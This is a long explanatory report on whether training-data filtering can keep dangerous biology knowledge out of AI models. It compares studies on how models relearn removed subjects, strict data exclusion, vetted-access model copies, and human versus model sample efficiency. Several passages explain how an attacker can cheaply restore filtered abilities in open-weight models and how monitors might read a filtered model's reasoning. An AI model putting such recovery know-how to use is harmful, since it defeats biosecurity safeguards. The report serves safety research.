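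The filtered protein models still improved at the excluded subject as they grew. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (with a statistical uncertainty of 13 to 60 percent) and 99 percent as much on non-viral proteins. Evidently a larger model can learn something about viruses from non-viral proteins. So even with an almost perfect filter, the slowdown and the forbidden ability can both increase with model size.

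Maiwald and colleagues also restored the lost ability cheaply, even in the largest model, and they conclude that filtering is not a durable safeguard for open-weight models of this kind. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who compared filtering with other safeguards and found that it lasts much longer. Maiwald's team asked how much it would cost to undo filtering, which is little in both cases for someone who has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computation is not much of an obstacle. They expect that assembling the data would be, because it takes expertise, but they did not test this.

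The two studies of model size disagree about how recovery scales. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need a larger share on the main test. The disagreement matters because the speed of relearning is a fairly direct measure of marginal efficiency. However, a larger model can need a smaller share of its original training and still need more computation to catch up. Under Rathi and Radford's recipe, a model twice as large uses four times as much computation in pretraining, so its share could halve while the amount it needs doubles.

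### What other developers disclose

Outside these experiments, it is hard to tell how much companies filter or how well it works. Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, say that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements about filtering in 2025, including the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had evaluated the result.

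The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a more recent example. It describes removing duplicate text, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and personally identifying information. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models, so the harmful-content filtering it reports does not include anything like the biology filters above.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and that of ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also measured the effect and found that performance fell substantially on viral proteins but little on others.

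### Whether the trend extends to efficient learners

These studies don't show that filtering would work even better on models as sample-efficient as people. A supporter of filtering might argue that it would, because larger models are more sample-efficient and filtering works better on them. But in all of the studies, the larger models were more efficient only because they were larger. None of the teams compared its models with ones trained by a method that learns more from each page.

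Increasing model size alone improves sample efficiency only to a limited extent, which the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues can roughly estimate. Suppose a model of 61 million parameters is trained on 1.2 billion tokens. According to the equation, a model of 1.8 billion parameters reaches the same loss with about 260 million tokens, between four and five times fewer. Even an infinitely large model would need about 155 million, because extra parameters don't reduce the penalty for limited text. If the equation holds for such small amounts of data, Rathi and Radford's series therefore covers less than a fivefold range of sample efficiency, which is far smaller than the gap between models and people.

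A better training method would help both filtered and unfiltered models, so it could widen or narrow the gap between them. If it mostly improved learning from plentiful text, the unfiltered model would gain more, and filtering would look even more effective. If it mostly improved learning from a few pages, the filtered model would gain more, because it has only a few pages on the subject. People who worry about efficient learners have this second kind of method in mind. The scaling results don't rule it out, because larger models of the usual design improve in both respects at once.

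*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering. Mohri and colleagues study conditions close to the relevant ones, with large amounts of computation and scarce text, but they filtered for quality, not to exclude a subject. A direct test would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, using both an ordinary and a data-efficient method, and check whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widens with size. The test could filter out medicine, so it need not involve anything dangerous.

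Results on medicine may not carry over to narrower subjects. Medicine is a large part of Rathi and Radford's corpus, so removing it leaves a large gap in the training data. Text specifically about weapons is a much smaller part, and most of the science around it would remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews evidence suggesting that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic. Wei's remark that narrow filtering did little at Anthropic is consistent with this. As models grow, filtering might therefore become more effective for broad subjects but still disappoint for the narrow ones that developers most want to exclude.

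### Reasoning where a monitor can see it

If the trend reverses, Rathi and Radford still have their argument that a filtered model has to reason where a monitor can read it. They expect this to make jailbreaks harder too. Many jailbreaks disguise the question, and several pages of reasoning are harder to disguise.

One of Rathi and Radford's experiments suggests that filtering combines well with other safeguards. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Afterward, the token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text.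 But such a model can hardly distinguish one excluded field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make it discuss one and refuse the other.

They did not test the argument about visible reasoning, and models of 1.8 billion parameters would have been too small for a convincing test. The argument seems strongest for a model that looks things up, because a monitor can read the retrieved documents as well as the reasoning. It is weaker for a model that has learned the subject in training. If a future model could master a subject from one leftover textbook as thoroughly as today's models do from thousands of documents, it would need to reason aloud no more than an unfiltered model does.

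## The view that efficient learners make strict exclusion affordable

A more efficient learner can pick up a dangerous subject from fewer hazardous pages, but it also needs fewer harmless pages to learn everything else. Its developer could therefore discard every document that looks doubtful, or train only on a small corpus that people have checked in full. Either policy could leave far less hazardous text in the training data than today's filters do.

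Developers can't easily apply strict exclusion now because they are already running short of good text. Mohri and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens under the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, and repeating the smaller corpus only partly makes up the difference.

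The equation of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much strict filtering raises a model's loss. Limited text adds B/D^b to the loss, where D is the amount of training text and b is about 0.28, so a developer who keeps a fraction f of the text multiplies this term by 1/f^0.28. A training method that needs only a fraction f as much data cancels the increase.

| Share of text discarded | Rise in the penalty for limited text | Efficiency gain that cancels it |
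|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 1.09 times |
| 50% | 21% | 2 times |
| 90% | 91% | 10 times |
| 98% | 199% | 50 times |

O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 8 percent of documents, and the full quality pipeline that Mohri and colleagues tested removes about 98 percent of the text. The calculation assumes that the model would have learned as much from a discarded page as from one the developer keeps.

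### Whether strictness can keep pace

Greater efficiency also lowers n, so a filter that used to be good enough may fail. The earlier filter leaves 5 million hazardous tokens, half of what a learner with an n of 10 million needs. If a new training method makes models ten times more efficient at everything, n falls to 1 million and the filter no longer works.

But the new model also needs only a tenth of the harmless text. If the developer discards nine tenths of the remaining corpus at random, 500,000 hazardous tokens are left, again half of what the model needs, and the model still matches the old one in general ability. Any classifier better than chance should improve on this, because it discards hazardous text first.

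This argument has two problems. First, marginal efficiency may improve faster than from-scratch efficiency. If n falls a hundredfold while the need for general text falls only tenfold, the developer has to remove 99 percent of the remaining hazardous text while keeping a tenth of the rest, which random discarding can't do. Second, the developer has used the whole gain in efficiency for safety, so the new model is no better than the old one, while a competitor who kept all the text has a better one. A developer could match the abilities of earlier models with much less text, but strict exclusion could still put it at a disadvantage in a race.

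### Listing the bad and listing the good

A filter that removes only listed material, such as the word search that O'Brien and colleagues used, lets through whatever the list's makers did not think of. A protocol could pass if it is in a language the list doesn't cover or is full of a laboratory's private abbreviations. A developer can instead admit only material that somebody has approved. The protocol then stays out by default, and most mistakes exclude a useful page, which an efficient learner can do without.

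Whether people could approve the training data themselves depends on how much of it there is. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, or roughly 40 million tokens. At that rate, one person would need half a million years to read 20 trillion tokens, but ten years to read 400 million, which is roughly what a person takes in by adulthood. A small team could therefore read all the training data for a model that learned about as efficiently as a person. The team would still need to recognise dangerous passages, and a model trained on approved textbooks might infer what the textbooks leave out or look it up.

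Existing quality filters are a poor substitute for such a team, even though some also work by selecting good text. DCLM-Baseline keeps only the tenth of an already filtered corpus that scores highest on a classifier, but a quality classifier would not reject a well-written virology paper for its subject, and may even favour it. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text, because they needed enough biomedical text to give their unfiltered models reasonable medical ability. When they trained on ordinary FineWeb, even models of 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant tests. Selecting for educational value apparently helped with the subject they wanted to remove, so a list of approved text would have to specify subjects as well as quality.

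### What aggressive filtering costs

Rathi and Radford tested a less extreme version of strict exclusion by lowering the threshold of their token classifier until it had high recall but low precision. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. In a companion experiment, the thresholds removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens.

With enough scale, stricter filtering brought the models closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and everything else well. Rathi and Radford explain that an aggressive filter removes almost all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and that a large model is sample-efficient enough to learn the other subjects from what remains. However, the stricter filters also made the models somewhat worse on all subjects.

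This result supports the argument, but text was not scarce in the experiment. Under the paper's recipe, a 521-million-parameter model trains on about 10 billion tokens, while FineWeb-Edu contains trillions. The result suggests that larger models cope better when a filter removes much of the harmless text along with the medical text. It doesn't show that a developer who already uses the whole web could give up half of it.

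O'Brien and colleagues also filtered too much on purpose. In the last stage of training, their word list flagged 9.36 percent of documents, while the version that added a classifier removed 4.96 percent. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of what the strict filter discarded at that stage as harmless. They made up for the missing text by training for slightly more than one pass over the rest, and they saw no loss of unrelated skills. They caution that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Their experiment is much closer to the top row of the table above than to the bottom one.

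A developer may not have to discard doubtful text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested GRAM, the method that confines each hazardous subject to its own removable part of the model, when half of the training data had no labels. They measured ability as a compute ratio, in which a score of 0.85 means that the model predicts a subject as well as an unfiltered model did after 85 percent of its training. An ordinary filter, which has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, left the model at 0.85 on the excluded subjects, while GRAM left it at 0.60. This fits Rathi and Radford's suggestion that such a model may send similar unlabelled text to the right part of itself, although Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that explanation.

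### One model for the public and another for vetted users

A filter with low precision does the most damage to a model's knowledge of subjects close to the one it targets, so strict exclusion would hurt biologists more than novelists. To make up for this, O'Brien, like Rathi and Radford, suggests giving vetted users a second copy of the model that is trained further on the removed text.

Wybitul describes how such vetting might work in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories by field and risk, and each category would have its own check. In a pathogen biology example, a user might need to prove their identity to get help with CRISPR gene-editing protocols, and might need a biosafety certificate to get answers about viral surface proteins. Wybitul's system controls which requests a model answers, but a developer could use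 the same checks to decide who gets the second model.

The arrangement makes sense only if restoring the text takes much less compute than training a second model from scratch. Rathi and Radford expect this, but they cite only their experiment with filters that start partway through training. They did not train a filtered model on the text that had been removed.

Roland and colleagues trained a base model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text that excluded virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a harmless stand-in for specialised code). They then made four branches of the model, training each on about 40 million tokens of one missing subject. They mixed general text into this second stage so that the branches would retain what the base model had learned.

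The branches came close to models trained from scratch on the matching filtered corpora. Producing all five versions took no more computation than one ordinary training run, while the separate models took five times as much. Roland and colleagues got similar results by freezing the base model and training a small add-on for each subject (a technique called LoRA), so the developer doesn't have to store five full models. The add-ons' results stayed close to those of separate filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

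This is good evidence that restoring a small subject takes little compute. But the four subjects together made up only 1 percent of the general text, and Roland and colleagues warn that the methods may diverge when the share is larger. A strict filter might remove half the corpus, and restoring all of that half would take a large part of the compute for a new training run. The developer could restore only the biology, but would then have to sort it from the other discarded text. Roland and colleagues also did not test the models after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

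An attacker who steals the public model can also try to restore the subject. Roland and colleagues simulated such an attack with about half a million tokens per subject, which is less than two of the 300,000-token textbooks in the earlier example. Larger models recovered less of the missing ability from this sample, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. The researchers expect that much more text would restore part of the ability. The arrangement therefore depends on the developer having far more material than the attacker, and this advantage would matter less if a model could learn the subject from one book.

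For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues mention a simpler option that needs no second round of training. The developer keeps the removed knowledge in a restricted database and gives the filtered model access to it only for trusted users. This would work because filtering leaves in-context learning intact, which is a weakness in other settings.

### The incentive to keep everything

Mohri and colleagues give developers a reason to do the opposite of strict exclusion. They applied their five quality filters to a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, making many passes over the data if necessary. They compared the lowest loss each version could reach, regardless of how much compute it took.

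As computation grew, the raw pool went from the worst choice to the best. For the smallest model, it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions, even with 100 billion tokens of training. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five, and it did so sooner for larger models.

The larger the pool of text, the longer a model must train before raw text gives better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with the 13 percent of it that the RefinedWeb filtering rules keep. For a model with a billion parameters, the raw text gave better results after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, the raw text never overtook the filtered text on the largest pool. A developer who wants to use the whole crawl therefore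 needs a very large model as well as long training.

To estimate how large, they extrapolated once with the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 600 and once with the number of passes fixed at four. Both calculations gave a crossing near 10^30 arithmetic operations for the 240-trillion-token crawl. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The two calculations agree, but both extrapolate from the same measurements to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

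The scrambled-word test described earlier suggests why raw text can win. Mohri and colleagues added up to eight times as much scrambled text as the original pool contained. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but at 330 million parameters, models trained on every mix except the one with the most scrambled text overtook the model trained on the original pool alone after around 11 billion tokens. They also tried adding strings of random letters, which contain nothing to learn, and these did less harm as models grew. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to process junk separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

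*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives more support to strict filtering. DCLM-Baseline contains the best-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb text. In the paper's largest experiment, which trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens in total, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text. The result depended on stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. Ten passes scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much.

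Repeated text was still less effective than fresh text, since a single pass over the same amount of fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550. Better methods of stretching a small corpus might narrow this gap. The NeurIPS study also concedes that when text is much scarcer than computation, a couple of passes over the looser corpus would probably beat many passes over the strict one. Mohri and colleagues examined this situation, so strict selection looks workable at moderate computing budgets but a growing disadvantage beyond them.

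### What the quality experiments imply for a hazardous subject

Both studies are about quality, and neither removed a subject and checked whether the model had failed to learn it.

The findings of Mohri and colleagues count against discarding most of the web, whether by setting a very low threshold or by admitting only approved text. They have little bearing on removing one narrow subject. A developer could remove the virology and still keep all the spam and scrambled pages. If that takes out a few percent of the corpus, the equation above suggests a small loss of general ability. The model would also get worse at predicting virology, which is the aim of the filtering.

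The NeurIPS result suggests that a developer can make up for the excluded text by repeating safe text, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale. But a small, high-quality corpus is not necessarily safe, because a quality filter may keep the best-written pages on a dangerous subject.

Better sample efficiency would not necessarily remove the incentive to keep all the data. A method that learns more from each page would also learn more from the pages a strict developer throws away. The incentive would weaken only if general ability stopped improving much with additional text, so that a model trained on a tenth of the web was nearly as good as one trained on all of it.

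A developer could also be strict in some fields and lenient in others, discarding anything doubtful in microbiology and chemistry while keeping nearly all text on history, law and cooking. This might remove only a few percent of the whole corpus but a large part of its biology. That would mostly hurt the scientists Wei worried about, and the developer would need the second model or the restricted database to serve them.

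## How much data people and models need

A person encounters at most a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers roughly agree on these figures but disagree about whether the gap means that models are poor learners.

### Counting the words

Nobody has recorded every word a person hears while growing up, so estimates extrapolate from samples. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper and a lower bound. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or roughly 200 million by the age of 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds around 10 million words a year, which over 10 to 15 years could bring the total as high as 400 million. A child in an environment with little language may hear only 100,000 words a month and, without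 much reading, would have taken in about 30 million by the age of 20.

Other estimates fit within these bounds. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, by La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, uses a common figure of under 100 million tokens by age 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and estimates about 200 million tokens by adulthood, which implies about 16 hours a day around language.

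Frank compared people with models trained on 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens and found that the models had used three to five orders of magnitude more data. Training corpora have grown a lot since then. Among open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each used about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates that the leading models used tens to hundreds of trillions.

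| Person | Words by adulthood | Tokens in the model's corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader (Frank's upper bound) | 400 million | 15 trillion | 38,000 |
| Patel's estimate | 200 million | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| Patel's estimate | 200 million | 200 trillion | 1 million |
| Little language (Frank's lower bound) | 30 million | 40 trillion | 1.3 million |

The table counts each word as one token, which slightly overstates the ratios. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold". By his count of human words, a gap that large would require a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would give a ratio of only 50,000. For a typical adult and a corpus whose size has been published, 100,000 is a better round number.

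The ratio compares how much data each learner took in, not how much it needed. Some of the ratio reflects breadth, since a corpus of 40 trillion tokens covers tax law, organic chemistry, Hungarian and a great deal of source code, and no adult knows all of that. But breadth can't explain everything. Frank points out that adults could pass most of the tests researchers were giving models in 2023 after taking in far less language than the models.

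### Whether the senses make up the difference

Counting only words leaves out the other things people see, hear and touch. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* compares a three-year-old with Llama 65B, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. A child who is awake 12 hours a day has about 47 million waking seconds in three years, so the child receives more data than the model if the senses take in more than about 474,000 bits a second. The essay puts the figure for the eyes alone at 26 billion bits a second, based on 576 million points per eye and 23 bits for the colour of each point. That is surely far too high for what reaches the brain, but even if the estimate were 50,000 times too high, the child would still have received more data than the model.

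A LessWrong post mentioned earlier, which argues that most of the efficiency gap comes from unfair comparisons, uses a lower figure. Measurements of retinal cells in guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. By age 12, a child's two eyes together would have sent about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. That is roughly fifteen times the 1.6 × 10^14 bits in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits per token.

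Patel also considers sensory input but puts it at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Converting the retinal estimate at the same four bits per token gives 600 trillion tokens by age 12, which is thousands of times more. Patel doesn't show a calculation, but the difference probably comes from redundancy. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns almost nothing new. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* correctly replies that web text is redundant too, but two web pages on the same football match surely differ more than two consecutive seconds of looking at a wall. Without an agreed way to discount repetition, it is hard to say which learner has received more information.

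Blind and deaf people provide a better test because, as Patel notes, they may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everybody else. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI alignment and how the brain learns, made the same point in reply to the LessWrong post. He recalled, without checking, that over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, and he called the calculation controversial. If the quantity of sensory data made people efficient learners, people blind from birth should be at a severe disadvantage, and they aren't. Byrnes added that anyone who counts people's visual data should also count the images in models' training data.

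This is a strong argument against the idea that quantity explains the gap, but a weaker one against the idea that words are easier to learn alongside some experience of the things they name, since blind children still handle cups and climb stairs. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. This is less convincing because he gives no count of signed language, and a child in a signing household may receive plenty of it.

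### What evolution could supply

Another common objection is that evolution has already done much of a person's learning. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be recorded in two bits because it is one of four letters. That comes to about 750 megabytes, less than Patel's own figure of 3 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for the current frontier, takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, over ten thousand times the size of the genome.

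Although people clearly do not inherit anything like a finished set of weights, they could inherit a few good assumptions, which take little space and would give them a useful head start. In the two versions of this idea that Frank describes, infants either are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events or have brains wired to acquire it quickly. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error or success that guide it. Any of these could greatly reduce the data a child needs.

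None of this helps much with the last stage of an education. People did not evolve to learn virology, and a student who learns it from a textbook relies mostly on reading skills and school science. For the same reason, Patel argues that evolution might explain why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but not why trained models still need so much data for each new skill.

### How much prior knowledge matters

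Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They then redrew the game to hide different familiar cues, without changing its layout or the shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible, but not what the goal was.

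| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
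| Dummy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Hiding the cues together had a much larger effect than hiding any one of them. In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the average leaves out those who quit, it understates how hard that version was.

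The most useful cues were also the most general. Players lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were than when they could not tell a key from a spike. Dubey and colleagues note that infants begin to perceive objects at around two months, long before they can recognise particular ones quickly. So people's advantage in the game comes partly from what they have known since infancy, which is not counted in their hours of practice.

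A second comparison suggests how much of the gap this explains. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the familiar cues and 6,500 after the team removed many of those cues. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million in both cases. People's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining gap is large, but the players still had knowledge that the program lacked, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a figure to the left. On the larger game, changing either of these raised people's average time to about three minutes. The experiments show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but they can't show whether people would still learn faster than the program without any.

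A commenter on the LessWrong post cited a program with built-in knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals that learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people do. Byrnes objected that the program was not a deep-learning system, so it was not evidence about deep learning's sample efficiency. He is right, but the program suggests that a learner can be efficient without an exotic learning method if it starts with the right assumptions. A pretrained language model also starts with many assumptions, some of them useful for learning science.

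### Spending computation to save data

Developers have also trained models on ever more text because new text has usually been cheaper than the extra computation needed to learn more from old text. The LessWrong post argues that the brain was in the opposite situation, with little data and an enormous number of connections. Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that unlimited size alone would reduce the need only about tenfold.

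Some game-playing programs can learn well from little data. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was above the human baseline, but it beat the human score on only 15 of them and did very badly on some that reward long exploration.

Byrnes doesn't think such methods close the gap with people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million. A person who replays a game in their head takes in little else meanwhile, so the replay uses up part of their lifetime, as a real game would.

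Byrnes's count is a reasonable way to compare a program with a brain, but the wrong way to judge a filter. He grants that such methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data is strictly limited, and a filter creates this situation for one subject. If a filter misses a textbook, the developer may train on it several times, or have another model rephrase it along with the rest of the corpus. Whether the filter has missed too much depends only on how much original text it let through. A method could therefore leave models far less efficient than people by Byrnes's count and still make filtering harder.

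### Practice for each new skill

According to Patel, companies pay hundreds of experts for each new skill they teach a pretrained model. These experts include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic securities filings. The model also attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times in reinforcement learning, while a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

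This is evidence about what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to become competent. A customer wants a legal assistant that rarely makes mistakes, and the last few percentage points of reliability may take most of the examples. Patel doesn't show how well the models would do with a tenth of the data. His examples are also about performing a task well, which requires practice and correction. Learning the contents of a virology textbook may take much less data, though a model would need more than textbook knowledge to guide someone through difficult laboratory work.

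Driving is the other well-known example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience of the physical world. The LessWrong post attributes this partly to the car's computer, which limits the size of the model, because small models need more data than large ones. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters.

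Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with years of fleet data, but he claims that no known learning algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did. The post put the chance at 60 percent that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with a few additions, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Even by this optimistic guess, the model would need far more driving practice than a person's 30 hours.

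### Learning by acting

Unlike a model in pretraining, a child can choose what to learn from next. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The researchers attribute the difference to how children learn rather than how much information they receive. Children point at things, crawl towards new toys and take part in conversations. Pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next, whether or not the model needs it. A test in which the learner chooses its own actions might therefore compare children and models more fairly.

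The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine reasoning, has designed one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, each with several levels that get harder. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, keys, flowers and conventions such as green for "go", which removed some of the knowledge that helped Dubey's players. They kept more general knowledge about objects, simple geometry and basic physics.

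The score depends on the number of actions a system takes, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten people try each game. For each level, the researchers rank those who completed it by their number of actions and take roughly the middle result as the human baseline, h. A system that completes the level in a actions scores

(h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25 percent on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Very short solutions earn only a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5, so a system that matches people on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67 percent. The total score is the average over all games.

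Most people would score below 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Games were included only if at least two of the ten testers could complete them, and the baseline for each level excludes testers who failed it. OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average tester would score 48 percent.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best system scored 0.5 percent. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The latest results, from 3 September, depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning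 between moves and condenses long histories.

The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so it is better for comparing them with each other. The Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that two similar settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. Some of the low scores under the stricter conditions therefore came from forgetting.

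With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. At least in these small worlds, a trained model can now learn from less interaction than a typical successful human player does.

The result is limited to games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. A high score could also reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on many puzzles like those in the two previous versions of the test. The new version makes such preparation harder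 by keeping the scored games private and unlike the public ones.

Astra also learned each game in context, without any change to its weights. Its score is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with a document it looks up than of what it would retain from training on a document that a filter missed.

### From the whole corpus to one subject

The amount that matters for a filter is n, the number of tokens a trained model needs to master one more subject. Suppose a person can learn a subject from a 300,000-token textbook. If models needed 100,000 times as much text as people at every stage, n would be 30 billion tokens, and filters could safely miss a lot of text on the subject.

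The experiments described earlier suggest that n is much smaller than 30 billion. Roland and colleagues largely restored a missing subject with about 40 million tokens, about 750 times fewer. The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues had not fully caught up after 300 million tokens, but even that is only a hundredth of 30 billion. Both teams compared their models with other small models, which had not mastered the subject as a good student would, so these figures do not give n for a leading model. But they do show that the headline ratio overstates how much text a trained model needs on a new subject.

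The ratio can even rise while n falls. If a developer doubles the general text in a corpus, the ratio also doubles, and the model looks less efficient by that measure. But the model now knows more of the chemistry and biology around an excluded subject, so it may need less text to learn the subject itself. The growth of training corpora from one trillion to 40 trillion tokens is therefore no reason to think that filters can safely miss more text on that subject.

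## What models learn from a child-sized corpus

Researchers can study the gap more directly by training a model on only as much text as a child gets and testing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, has done this since 2023. Its best models have learned grammar almost as well as people know it, but very little about the world.

### The corpora and the rules

The BabyLM Challenge allows 100 million words of training text in its Strict track and 10 million in its Strict-Small track. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the larger limit comes from rounding up 84 million words, their highest estimate of what a child takes in by age 12. The smaller limit is the number of words a child hears in the first two to five years.

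More than half of the first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31 percent, Wikipedia and its Simple English edition 25 percent, and child-directed speech only 5 percent. The current corpus has 28 million words of child-directed speech and 25 million of children's stories (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may substitute other text within the limit.

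The organisers also had to clean the corpus. An analysis had found that it contained a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences, including some racist and sexualised material, than the training text of larger models, so even a small corpus from innocent-sounding sources needs checking.

In 2023 entrants could train on the same text as often as they liked. Since 2025 the leaderboard has accepted only models that process at most 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict. Repetitions count toward these limits, which usually allow ten epochs. Gul and colleagues consider hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child, and they don't want the best-funded teams to win by training longest.

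### What the tests measure

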